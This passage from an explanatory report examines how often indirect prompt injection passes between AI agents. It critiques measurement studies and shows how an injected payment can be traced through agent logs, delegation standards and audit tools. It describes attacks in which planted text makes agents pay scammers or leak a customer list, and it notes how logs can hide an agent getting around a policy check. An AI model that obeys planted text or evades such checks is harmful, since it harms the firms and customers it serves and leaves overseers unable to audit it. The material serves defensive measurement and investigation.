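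Much of this text is also old. Of the pages the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained planted instructions at that time. The count therefore measures how much planted text is on the web, not how many new attacks begin each month.

Examples from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt the AI reading them, mostly by making it produce garbage such as random numbers. Site owners wrote thousands more as a defense, to keep AI companies from copying their pages or to catch automated visitors. Only 157 contained destructive commands, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Totals like these depend heavily on a few sites. One instruction, which told the agent to send its user to another website, appeared 1,262 times on a single host.

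Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would follow 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest, at 8 per cent, for small models that received the page as plain text. None of the models had tools, so the worst result was a strange summary. The wholesaler's trouble also began with a strange summary, but in this study no second agent received it.

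Google ran a similar search in 2026 on monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. It used its Gemini model to sort the matches, and people checked the results. Most were pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking, or attempts to keep AI agents away, and the few that aimed to steal data were crude. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

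Google examined web pages rather than agents, and reported no case of an agent following an injected instruction. AI News (2026) nevertheless wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", and attributed the warning to Google's researchers.

Other security companies published hand-picked examples. Palo Alto Networks, the parent company of Unit 42, described 12 cases from its monitoring data. Separately, it analysed a scam advertisement with 24 hidden prompts meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. The company knew of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewer in real use. It graded severity by the action requested, so a hidden request to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent ever read it. It also reported that 14.2 per cent of its detections involved attempts to destroy data, but not the total number of detections.

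Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, found the ten examples in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* by searching for four phrases. They range from an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal to a request for a poem about corn. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes" but identifies no agent that executed one. He also takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling, but this is weak evidence because Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95 per cent of their instances, including the harmless ones. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

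Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a test in which the security company sent an agent that could make payments to a real scam page. The page was disguised as software documentation and demanded $3 for a licence. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested, though the money was fake and the agent had no spending limit. The scammer's real cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that they came from earlier attacks. The page also offered the same payment options to human visitors, so even a $3 payment could have come from a person.

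| Source | What it examined | What it found | Did any agent or model obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | Planted text on 9,676 pages | Models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 summarising runs |
| Google | Snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | 32 per cent more malicious cases; no counts | Not tested |
| Palo Alto Networks | Its monitoring data, size not given | 12 described cases and a scam advertisement | No confirmed success against ad reviewers |
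| Sewani | Live websites, number not given | Ten examples | None identified |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | A payment scam and a fake cryptocurrency site | Four of 26 models paid, in a test |

All these searches would probably have missed the Grok theft. It began with a post on X, and Common Crawl contains little from social media. The attacker also wrote in Morse code, which wouldn't match a list of English phrases. Common Crawl doesn't cover private email either, which the stranger used to reach the wholesaler.

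### Increases and surveys

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring what reaches AI systems in use, because it draws on prompts that the company's products observed. Detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1 per cent of observed prompts. Check Point treats length as a sign of indirect injection, since attacks hidden in documents or web pages tend to be longer. The headline on its promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), is "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", but the text beneath refers only to longer malicious payloads.

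It's unclear what the 1 per cent is a share of. The report refers to observed prompts, but a chart in Check Point's blog post on the findings shows detection rates by payload size, so the base could be long prompts only.

Many of the detections could also be false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 contains planted text, a filter that catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 0.9 per cent of innocent prompts will flag about 0.9 per cent of all prompts, and only about one flag in a hundred will be correct. Check Point's filter may be much better than this, but readers can't tell from the detection rate without knowing the filter's error rates. A detection also doesn't show what the agent would have done with the prompt.

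Percentage increases are easy to quote without a total. If a company reports that attacks rose by 340 per cent, there were 4.4 times as many as before, but that could mean a rise from 5 to 22 or from 50,000 to 220,000. The count may also have risen because the company gained customers or added a detection rule. Using such a figure requires both counts, their dates and the number of prompts or pages examined each time.

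Surveys have a different weakness, because they count firms, not tasks. Suppose a survey finds that half of firms had an incident with an AI agent last year. If each task carries the same small risk r, and each firm ran n tasks, the share of firms with at least one incident is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ,

which equals one half when r is about 0.69/n. For firms that ran 1,000 tasks, that means one incident in about 1,400 tasks. For firms that ran a million, it means one in about 1.4 million. The same headline is consistent with risks a thousandfold apart.

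Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. "Incident" might include an agent that deleted the wrong file or an employee who pasted a contract into a chatbot. More people will say yes to a question about suspected incidents than to one about losses, and managers can't report an injection that nobody noticed. To estimate how often injections pass between agents, a survey would have to ask whether an agent took a harmful action because of text that an outsider had planted and another agent had passed on, and few managers could answer that from memory.

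### The promptware cases

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, offer what looks like stronger evidence that attackers already exploit these weaknesses at scale. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a form of malware, which they call promptware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access, when the planted text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation, when the text gets the model past its safety training.
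3. Reconnaissance, when the text makes the model look for files and tools it can use.
4. Persistence, when the text survives in a memory or document.
5. Command and control, when the attacker can send new instructions.
6. Lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Action on the objective, such as stealing data.

They applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract, at least 21 of the attacks pass through four or more stages. The introduction gives at least 15, which is the number from 2025 and 2026 alone. The results table and a count of the rows in the case table both give 22.

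Whichever figure is right, it doesn't measure exploitation. The case table names a target product for each of the 22 attacks but no victim. The clearest loss in the table came from a shorter, three-stage attack in which somebody persuaded the AI agent Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa was a public game whose players paid to try to talk the agent into releasing its prize money, so it is doubtful whether this was theft. It would also fail the planting test, because the winner typed directly to the agent and no second agent took part.

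Brodt and colleagues also cite a theft of ether, a cryptocurrency, from the trading agent aixbt as an example of what promptware can do, though it isn't in their table. One of the two news reports they cite instead attributes the loss to unauthorised access to a dashboard. If that is correct, it was a theft with stolen access, like the one at Binance.

Attacks with at least four stages rose from none of three cases in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and 2026. This trend is in published research, and one researcher, Rehberger, is the credited source for 12 of the 36 cases, including eight of the 22 with at least four stages. His site, embracethered.com, also supplied many of the Agent Incident Registry's records. If he had published nothing for a year, the trend would have looked different even if criminal activity had stayed the same.

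Few of the cases involve a chain of agents. Eleven include lateral movement, but that label covers several kinds of spread, such as one agent using its permissions to open another application. Only Prompt Infection, the 2024 demonstration by Lee and Tiwari, has the label "cross-agent". A few others could also meet the test for a second action. In the Morris II demonstration, an email assistant copies the malicious instructions into its outgoing messages, where other people's assistants read them. AgentHopper, also a demonstration by researchers, spreads between coding assistants through code repositories. The paper is good evidence that such attacks are possible, including against widely used products, but it contains no documented case of a chain that harmed anyone.

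### A funnel with invented numbers

Without a measured rate, one can extend the earlier formula for expected incidents to include the chance that someone notices an incident and reports it publicly. Every number in this example is invented.

| Step | Assumed share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| One agent delegates a task to another | | 1,000,000 |
| The task meets planted text | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
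| An agent follows the text or passes it on as an instruction | 5 per cent | 50 |
| A second agent acts on it and causes harm | 30 per cent | 15 |
| Somebody notices | 20 per cent | 3 |
| Somebody publishes an account | One in three | 1 |

The estimate depends heavily on the share of tasks in which an agent encounters planted text. If that share is 1 per cent and the other assumptions stay the same, a million tasks would produce 150 harmful incidents, ten of which would be published. At 0.001 per cent, a million tasks would produce 0.15 harmful incidents on average, and it would take about 100 million tasks to produce one published account.

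Khodayari's figure can be used to make a rough estimate for web browsing. If an agent opened 50 random pages per task, it would encounter planted text in about 0.04 per cent of tasks. Most of that text would be only requests for random numbers or bans on copying, so the agent would encounter instructions to do real damage in a far smaller share of tasks. The figure can't be used to estimate the rate for email.

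The funnel can also be used in reverse, to estimate the number of harmful incidents from the number published. One published incident implies 15 harmful ones if people notice 20 per cent of them and publish a third of those they notice. At the same publication rate, it implies 150 if people notice only 2 per cent, and three if they notice all of them.

These multipliers don't fit the Grok theft, which was almost certain to be noticed because the agents' exchange was public, the transfer appeared on a blockchain, and Bankrbot announced it. A payment that leaves a wholesaler's bank account because of an email is much easier to miss. The Grok theft is therefore weak evidence of how many less visible incidents there are, and a single multiplier for both kinds would be wrong for at least one of them.

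Errors in the five shares also compound. If all five were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the predicted number of published incidents would be off by a factor of 243. Independent errors would partly cancel, but would still leave an uncertainty of about twelvefold in either direction. Chance adds further uncertainty, because even if every share in the table were right and the incidents were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no published incident in a given million tasks.

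### What a count of zero allows

Suppose the firm that runs the wholesaler's agents checks 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no incident. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of tasks checked. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 tasks, the upper bound is 0.03 per cent. If the platform handles 10 million tasks a day, there could still be 3,000 incidents a day. There could also be none, since the bound is not an estimate. To lower the bound to one in a million, the firm would have to check about 3 million tasks.

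The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every incident they see. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 0.06 per cent.

Independence matters even more, because tasks at the same firm tend to share a model, permissions and correspondents, so when one is safe the others probably are too. Suppose the 10,000 tasks consist of 100 from each of 100 firms, and the correlation between tasks at the same firm is 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1, or 10.9, which makes the sample equivalent to about 917 independent tasks. The bound then rises to 0.33 per cent, or about 33,000 incidents a day.

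This formula can't be applied to a lack of news reports, because nobody drew a sample and the tasks that went wrong may be the ones nobody checked.

### Estimating from overlapping lists

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark n₁ fish, return them, and later catch n₂, of which m carry a mark. The marked share of the second catch should be close to the marked share of the lake, so the estimated total is

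N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The same formula could in principle estimate the total number of incidents from two catalogues. If one lists 40 incidents, the other lists 30, and 10 appear in both, the estimate is 120.

This works only if both catalogues cover the same set of incidents, every incident is equally likely to enter a given catalogue, and appearing in one does not affect the chance of appearing in the other. Someone also has to match the records correctly, which is hard when one catalogue lists a campaign and the other lists each event.

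Catalogues that draw on the same press reports break these rules, and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and the press covered 50. If two catalogues each include 40 of those 50, chosen at random, they will share 32 on average. The formula then gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which is the number of incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 950. Adding a third catalogue based on the same newspapers would make the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. If two catalogues are designed to cover different kinds of incidents, the overlap is too small and the estimate comes out too high.

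The security companies' lists of websites show how the method works on real data. Palo Alto Networks lists 16 addresses with planted text, Zscaler lists 11 and Sewani lists ten. The Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler lists have one site in common, a fake running blog that tries to make agents buy shoes. The Palo Alto Networks and Sewani lists also have one in common, the site with the $5,000 PayPal order, and the Zscaler and Sewani lists have none.

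| Lists compared | Shared sites | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks and Sewani | 1 | 160 |
| Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler | 1 | 176 |
| Sewani and Zscaler | 0 | None, because the formula divides by zero |

Khodayari and colleagues had confirmed planted text on 2,042 hosts, more than ten times either estimate. The comparison isn't exact, because many of those hosts carried defensive text that the companies may not have been looking for. The estimates are also fragile, since one more shared site would cut either of them in half.

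Capture-recapture would be more useful with lists from independent sources, such as a bank's fraud claims and a platform's own security reviews. Even then, it couldn't count incidents that had no chance of entering either list.

### Audits, decoys and vendor data

A random audit would give the most direct estimate. A platform would pick tasks at random, including ones nobody had complained about, and reviewers would check whether planted text had passed from one agent to another and caused harm. Because each task would have a known chance of being picked, the platform could scale the result up to all its tasks.

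It makes sense to concentrate on risky tasks but also to sample the others. Suppose that 100,000 of a platform's 10 million daily tasks involve both outside text and the power to move money. Reviewers check 2,000 of these and find two incidents, for an estimated 100 a day. They also check 8,000 of the remaining 9.9 million tasks and find none. By the rule of three (3/n), those tasks could still contain as many as about 3,700 incidents a day, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks that seemed safe.

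Decoy systems can measure how often attackers try. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks through a network of decoy servers, recorded around 91,000 sessions probing language-model systems in one quarter, according to Check Point's blog post. Those sessions targeted exposed servers, so the count doesn't measure planted instructions. A decoy that did would be an inbox with a mail agent behind it and a payments agent connected to a fake bank. It would show how much planted text arrives and how often attacks from real attackers, rather than researchers, get past both agents.

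Decoys are biased too, because they attract attackers who send the same email to everyone and miss those who study a particular firm before writing. They also can't measure harm, because there is no victim.

Firms could also use harmless markers to measure how often outside text passes from one agent to another. Brodt and colleagues discuss canary tokens, unique strings that a defender places in sensitive data to detect when someone takes it. A firm could put similar strings in a sample of its incoming documents and count how many reach a second agent. This would not measure how often agents follow instructions in that text.

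Only the companies that run agents can supply the denominator, which is the number of times one agent passes content to another. Khodayari's study counts web pages, and Check Point reports a share of prompts without the total, so neither provides that number. The number of OpenAI agents that used the improvised message board is known, at about 1,200, but they were all working on one benchmark and no outsider had planted anything.

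A platform could replace most of the invented numbers in the funnel by publishing a few totals for the same period:

- tasks that one agent delegated to another
- delegated tasks in which an agent had read text from outside the organisation
- tasks that its filters flagged, with error rates from a hand-checked random sample of flagged and unflagged tasks
- confirmed cases in which a second agent acted, with and without harm.

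Bankr could provide a narrow but useful figure by counting the payment orders that Bankrbot accepted from accounts run by other language models between the loss of its block on Grok and the theft on 4 May. A theft after 20 such orders would suggest a badly exposed system, while a theft after 200,000 would look more like a rare failure.

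## Reconstructing the chain from logs

Before a platform can count a case as confirmed, an investigator has to trace it back to the text that an outsider planted. The investigator usually has to start from the harmful action, because nobody has noticed anything else. How far back they can trace it depends on which logs the companies running the agents chose to keep.

### One payment, traced backwards

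Suppose the wholesaler has added an orchestrator. The owner gives it one request each morning, and it assigns the reading to the mail agent and the paying to the payments agent. On the day of the stranger's email, a complete log might look like this:

| Entry | Source | Follows from | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner | | Request to summarise new mail and pay invoices that match orders |
| 2 | Orchestrator | 1 | Task A, for the mail agent: summarise the new messages |
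| 3 | Mail agent | 2 | Full text of message 17, from an unknown sender, including the hidden line |
| 4 | Mail agent | 3 | Summary: urgent payment of £4,000 to account 4471 before noon (source: message 17) |
| 5 | Orchestrator | 4 | Task B, for the payments agent: pay £4,000 to account 4471 before noon |
| 6 | Payments agent | 5 | Payment order for £4,000 to account 4471, using credential P2 |
| 7 | Bank | 6 | Confirmation of payment |

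The investigator reads the table from the bottom up:

1. Identify the harmful action. Entry 6 sends £4,000 to account 4471.
2. Identify the agent and credential behind it. The payments agent used P2, its own credential. If P2 had been in use from an unfamiliar computer, this might be ordinary theft.
3. Find the message that prompted the action, which is task B.
4. Find the agent that sent the message, and what that agent had received. The orchestrator wrote task B after reading the mail agent's summary.
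5. Find the outside content at the start of the trail. The mail agent had opened message 17.

The text went from the mail agent to the orchestrator, and then to the payments agent. The account number provides a separate check. If 4471 does not appear in the order book or in any record before message 17, it almost certainly came from the stranger's email.

Even this log doesn't quite prove that the hidden line caused the payment. The visible part of the email might have looked enough like an invoice to fool the agents by itself. A rerun with a matched control, as in ROGUE-AI, would help settle that if the same models are still available.

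### The same payment with worse logs

Suppose the firm kept only final outputs. The owner has the orchestrator's closing report ("12 messages summarised, one invoice paid") and the bank's confirmation, which are enough to prove the loss but little else. If message 17 is still in the inbox, the investigator can find it by searching for the account number and will then have good reason to suspect injection. But the investigator can't show which agent read the email, or whether one agent passed the instruction to another.

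If the firm kept every entry but stored the mail agent's summary instead of the email, it can trace the route between the agents but not what started it. The mail agent might have followed a hidden instruction, treated a forged invoice as real or misread an old quotation, and all three could produce the same summary. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, warns of a similar loss when a workflow reduces a worker agent's output to a statement that "the agent decided" something, because the summary no longer shows whether the decision was delegated or the agent's own.

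In the last version, another company runs the payments agent, so the wholesaler's log ends at entry 5, when task B is sent. The wholesaler can prove that planted text became a payment order, and the bank can prove that money left the account, but only the other company can show that its agent acted on task B and not on some other message. Read alone, that company's log contains a valid order from a customer's agent and no sign of the injection. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats such split records as a normal feature of systems that span several vendors.

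| What survives | Planting | Following | Second action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | Proved | Very probable | Proved | Proved |
| Final outputs | Only if the email survives | Not proved | Not proved | Proved |
| Summary instead of the email | Only if the email survives | Only if the email survives | Proved | Proved |
| First company's log only | Proved | Very probable | Not proved | Proved |

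Developers can prepare for missing logs to some extent. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can later tell which agent wrote each part of a text. With four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent only 22 to 24 per cent of the time. At best, the method could show that the mail agent's words ended up in a report, but it couldn't recover the email that led the agent to write them.

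### When a correct answer is only a guess

When investigators give a language model a long log and ask where an instruction came from, its answer can be right without any evidence to support it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a study of 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank.

The agents had cited their sources with labels such as "in-3". The researchers asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6-luna, which earlier record each citation meant, but withheld the table that matched labels to records. In 28 cases nobody could answer without that table, and the correct response was to say so. Sonnet named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of its answers happened to match the full record. Luna named a source in 21, and 12 matched. In 11 cases both models guessed the same correct source, so asking a second model for confirmation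 would have made a guess seem well supported.

With the table restored, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that searched for matching text and looked up the labels gave the justified response in all 64 cases, with or without the table. For questions this narrow, an investigator should use the program.

The wholesaler's log has the same weak point. "Source: message 17" is useful only if the firm also keeps a record of which email was number 17 that morning. The citation also shows only what the mail agent listed as its source, which may differ from what influenced its output.

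### Tracing the planted text automatically

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, automated the backward search for a single agent. Their program needs a harmful tool call that someone has already spotted. It then works in four steps:

1. Go back to the latest user request before that call, and set the rest of the log aside.
2. Use the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which page, email or file led to each tool call.
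3. Compare each call with what the user's request allowed, including its target and any conditions.
4. Follow the unauthorised calls back to their origin. If that is outside content, report an injection. Otherwise the agent may simply have made a mistake.

The researchers mixed logs of successful attacks with 9,000 ordinary tool calls from five months of use. In 94 per cent of 600 attacks, the program found the exact log line where the planted text came in. In a comparison on 100 attacks, the best rival method found the line in 76 per cent of cases, and two general-purpose agents that read the log directly found it in about 70 per cent. Recognising an attack was much easier than finding its source. One rival method recognised 98 per cent of the attacks but located only 40 per cent of the entry points.

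One of their examples shows why an investigator should recover every step of an attack. A user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains instructions to register the attacker's login key and then clear the agent's working memory. An investigator who looked only at the cleared memory would leave the attacker's key in place.

The program depends heavily on the agents' recorded reasoning. When Yao and colleagues linked tool calls only by their order in time, the program's accuracy in finding the entry point fell from 91 to 74 per cent, and the share of the attacker's steps it recovered fell from 90 to 59 per cent. An agent's stated reasoning can be wrong, so they check it against the tool calls that actually ran.

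They didn't test chains of agents, where the third step would probably fail. In the payments agent's log, the "user request" is task B, which asks for exactly the payment the agent made. The payment looks unauthorised only after someone joins that log to the orchestrator's and compares the payment with what the owner wanted.

### Tracing through the source code

An application's log may not record enough detail to trace an incident. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) therefore combines the log with the application's source code. Its tool, Origin, looks for the "compromise entry point", the function call through which malicious content first entered the application.

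Developers first label the functions that exchange data with outside sources, such as web pages, or internal ones, such as the agent's memory. Origin then maps how data can flow through the code and groups functions by task. An investigator uses the log to identify a suspicious-looking task, queries Origin for the data that could have reached it, and narrows the results to particular variables.

In one case, the research assistant GPT-Researcher produced a false report from a poisoned document. The log ruled out some causes but left 1,518 function calls that could have let the content in, and checking them by hand would have taken hours. Using Origin, an analyst found the right one. The analyst also traced the other seven attacks, most of them with two queries. The eight attacks covered five open-source applications. Three existing code-analysis tools failed to confirm the route in 23 of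 24 attempts, even though the researchers gave them the correct start and end points.

The perfect score calls for some caution because it comes from only eight attacks. Origin grouped functions much less reliably, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.88. The only user trial had four participants and tested the labelling of functions, not an investigation. Origin also can't continue tracing the chain when a framework chooses a function in a way that isn't visible in the source code.

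The larger restriction is that Origin is meant for applications whose code fixes the order of steps. It excludes assistants such as OpenClaw, in which the model decides what to do next, though these best fit this report's definition of an agent. Origin did work on one coding agent in which the model chooses steps in a loop, because the injected content entered before the loop and did its damage after it.

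Origin returns a line of code, which may not be enough to identify the planted text. An investigator can name the poisoned file if the application logged what that line loaded. Otherwise, developers can use the result to see where they need to add logging.

Cai and colleagues describe one of the eight attacks as injection across agent boundaries. In MetaGPT, a system that writes software, an "architect" agent saved a specification to disk, an attacker altered the file, and an "engineer" agent wrote code from it. Under the four tests, this looks more like a single-agent injection, because the attacker changed the file directly and only the engineer followed the planted text.

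### Which agent made the mistake

Another line of research studies which agent caused a team of agents to fail, and at which step. Interest has grown quickly, and *RecordRoute* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agent failures, cites more than a dozen others on the problem. Much of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), Who&When tested three ways of using a model to find the fault: showing it the whole log, going through the log one step at a time, and repeatedly narrowing the search by half. Even leading models did very badly at finding the exact step.

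Researchers usually look for the "decisive error", which *DCFA* (2026) defines as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. They score the answers in two ways, described in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the method picks the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the chosen step belongs to the right agent, which is far easier to achieve. In a log with 60 steps split equally among three agents, a random guess would pick the right agent a third of the time and the right step one time in 60.

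Newer methods have improved on this. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compares, on both parts of Who&When. All of those methods still had markedly lower step accuracy than agent accuracy.

These methods are only partly useful for investigating an injection. They assume that the team gave a wrong final answer, but an agent under attack can finish the user's task correctly while also doing what the attacker wants, as in the case of the login key. They also identify the decisive error rather than the planted text. If the mail agent quotes the hidden line accurately and the orchestrator obeys it, the first mistake is the orchestrator's, and an investigator who stops there won't trace the line back to the stranger's email. A method that reliably picked out the faulty step would still save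 time by showing where to start looking for outside content.

### Why many incidents raise no alarm

All these methods need someone to notice a problem first. Ordinary programs often stop with an error message when they fail, but an agent can fail silently and go on to a wrong or unsafe result, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out. At the wholesaler, the credential was valid, the payment went through and no component reported a fault. An agent's final message may not reveal the problem either, since the ROGUE-AI team found that these messages often omitted the harm.

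An injection is harder to connect to its effect when time passes between them. If the mail agent saves the stranger's instruction to its memory on Monday and the payment follows on Thursday, Thursday's log contains no suspicious email. An investigator has to find out when the memory changed and then trace that change separately. Yao and colleagues tried this on 45 attacks that ran across sessions and found the entry point in more than 85 per cent, though they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

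Current tools also rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate events, according to Nian and colleagues. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. A log that contains only the sent email can't show whether the agent was correcting a mistake or getting around the check.

Effective defences can also hide a compromise. When the Executor blocked the unsafe tasks in Safin and colleagues' test, a log of completed actions would have shown no unsafe tasks, and a firm might have kept using the compromised Validator.

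### What standard traces record

An investigator joining several agents' logs needs to know which task each event belonged to, which event led to it and who authorised it. Existing standards cover tasks and causes much better than authorisation.

OpenTelemetry is a common standard for following a request through several pieces of software. Each request gets a trace identifier, and each operation within it gets its own identifier and a link to its parent operation. These identifiers and links are enough to rebuild the "follows from" column in the wholesaler's log if every component passes the identifiers on. The standard can also carry information about who delegated what, but Mishra and Sharad (2026) explain in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that it doesn't define what this information means or who may issue it. They add that OCSF, a standard format for security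 logs, treats delegation as an optional note.

The gap matters when one agent does two jobs. Suppose the owner has also given the payments agent a standing instruction to refund returned goods, and both jobs use the same credential and bank connection. If the log has no field for delegation, a payment could belong to either job, and the records would look identical. Mishra and Sharad give a simple proof that the events in any log that omits delegation can be assigned to delegations in at least two ways without changing an entry. An investigator can often use other clues, such as the amount, but can't recover the delegation from records that don't contain it.

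A session number isn't enough to reconstruct the chain, because a retry or a sub-agent on another system may start a new session, and the number alone doesn't show which session started which. Mishra and Sharad, of the log-analysis company Splunk, propose giving each delegation an identifier and linking it to its parent delegation. A gateway between the agents and their tools would issue the identifiers and attach them to every action. It would mark events that lack one as "unbound", so that missing data isn't mistaken for an absence of delegation. This method would miss actions that bypass the gateway.

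Login standards preserve part of the chain. OAuth lets a program act for a user without the user's password, and its Token Exchange extension can list each party that acted on behalf of another. When the chain crosses from one company to another, an identifier helps only if both companies store it and mean the same thing by it. For example, an agent-to-agent protocol may deliver a task correctly, but that helps an investigator little if the receiving company then discards the task's identifier.

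*SARC* proposes that every log entry record the agent that planned the action separately from the agent that carried it out. At the wholesaler, the orchestrator plans the payments and the payments agent makes them, but an ordinary log of bank payments would show only the payments agent.

### A signed record of delegated authority

A fuller record of authority appears in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026). When a person starts a task, infrastructure outside the model creates a signed "authorization envelope". The envelope identifies the task and the person, and states what the agents may do, for what purpose and within what limits. Its central part is a scope,

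S = (R, A, D, X),

where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the combinations of actions that nobody may perform in the same session. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to one whose role has scope S₂, the new scope is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The sub-agent gets only the permissions in both scopes, but all of the prohibitions from either, so authority can shrink at each hop but never grow.

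At the wholesaler, the owner's envelope might cover the inbox, the order book and the bank account. The mail agent's role only lets it read the inbox, so the gateway would refuse any payment it tried to make. That wouldn't stop the stranger, because task B reaches the payments agent from the orchestrator, which has authority to pay. The owner could list approved payees in the envelope. The owner could also prohibit the agents from reading outside mail and making payments in the same session, but then they couldn't pay genuine invoices that arrive by email.

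Muruaga's tests show the same limit. The system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks in one benchmark, because each had to combine two actions. About 60 per cent of the attacks meant to do direct harm still succeeded, typically by using one permitted action. The system also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and 13.9 without it. All the benchmarks were synthetic. The system doesn't connect actions across sessions, so it would miss an attack spread over several of them.

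The most useful part for an investigator is the evidence the gateway records. Before each action, it logs the action and its parameters, the agent, the agent's scope at that moment and the decision. If it can't write the record, it refuses the action. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Removing a record from the middle breaks the chain, but someone could delete the latest records unnoticed unless the latest hash is also stored elsewhere.

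These records would prove that the payments agent acted with authority from the owner, passed through the orchestrator, but they wouldn't contain the stranger's email. The firm needs a separate record of content, like entries 3 to 5 in the wholesaler's log, linked to these records by the same task identifiers.

### How much to keep

Good logging need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues report that checking each tool call and writing a signed record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Storage is also affordable, since a firm that runs 10,000 tasks a day and keeps 50 kilobytes for each needs about 180 gigabytes a year. Even the system that Nian and colleagues describe recorded the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of agents behind it.

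Privacy is a much better argument against keeping complete logs. A complete log of the mail agent's work is a second copy of the inbox, including customers' details and any passwords people have emailed. Mishra and Sharad avoid this by recording only metadata, such as which agent read which document and whether anything left the company. Their records would show that the mail agent opened message 17 and that a payment followed, but not whether the message contained an instruction. Mishra and Sharad place detecting instructions outside their system's scope.

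A reasonable compromise is to keep identifiers, parent links and hashes for a long time, and to keep the full text of outside content and messages between agents for a shorter time with tighter access controls. A hash of message 17 lets an investigator confirm later that the email in the inbox is the one the agent read. If someone has deleted the email, the investigator can't recover its text from the hash. Hashes of short items such as account numbers need a secret key, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

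The full text should stay outside the tamper-evident chain, with only its hash inside. Otherwise, deleting a customer's data on request would break the chain and look like an attempt to hide something. Credentials should be kept out of the log. The investigator can identify the one the agent used from the label P2, and someone who steals the log can't use it to spend money.

Stored text can also cause further harm if the firm later asks an AI agent to investigate. That agent will read the stranger's hidden line too, so it should not be able to make payments or send messages. The firm also has to keep the text long enough for someone to notice the missing money. If the owner checks the bank statement once a month, logs kept for only two weeks will often have been deleted by then.

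## Who has to report an incident, and why many need not

A firm that traces a loss to a planted email often does not have to report what it found. None of the main reporting laws in the EU or the United States is specifically about prompt injection. Each applies to a particular kind of harm, sector, product or developer, so a firm may have to file several reports about one attack and none about a very similar one.

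Suppose a furniture retailer in Belgium has an agent that answers customers' emails. A Dutch delivery company stores the retailer's customer list, and its agent takes requests from the retailer's agent. An attacker emails the retailer a hidden instruction to have the full list sent to an outside address for an "audit". The retailer's agent passes the request to the delivery company's agent, which sends out the names, home addresses and phone numbers of 6,000 people. The case meets all four tests for an injection passed between agents. The table shows which reporting rules would cover it in early December 2026.

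| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | First deadline | Does it cover the leaked list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection) | The firm responsible for the data | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Yes |
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | Mostly larger firms in listed sectors | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours | Possibly, for the delivery company |
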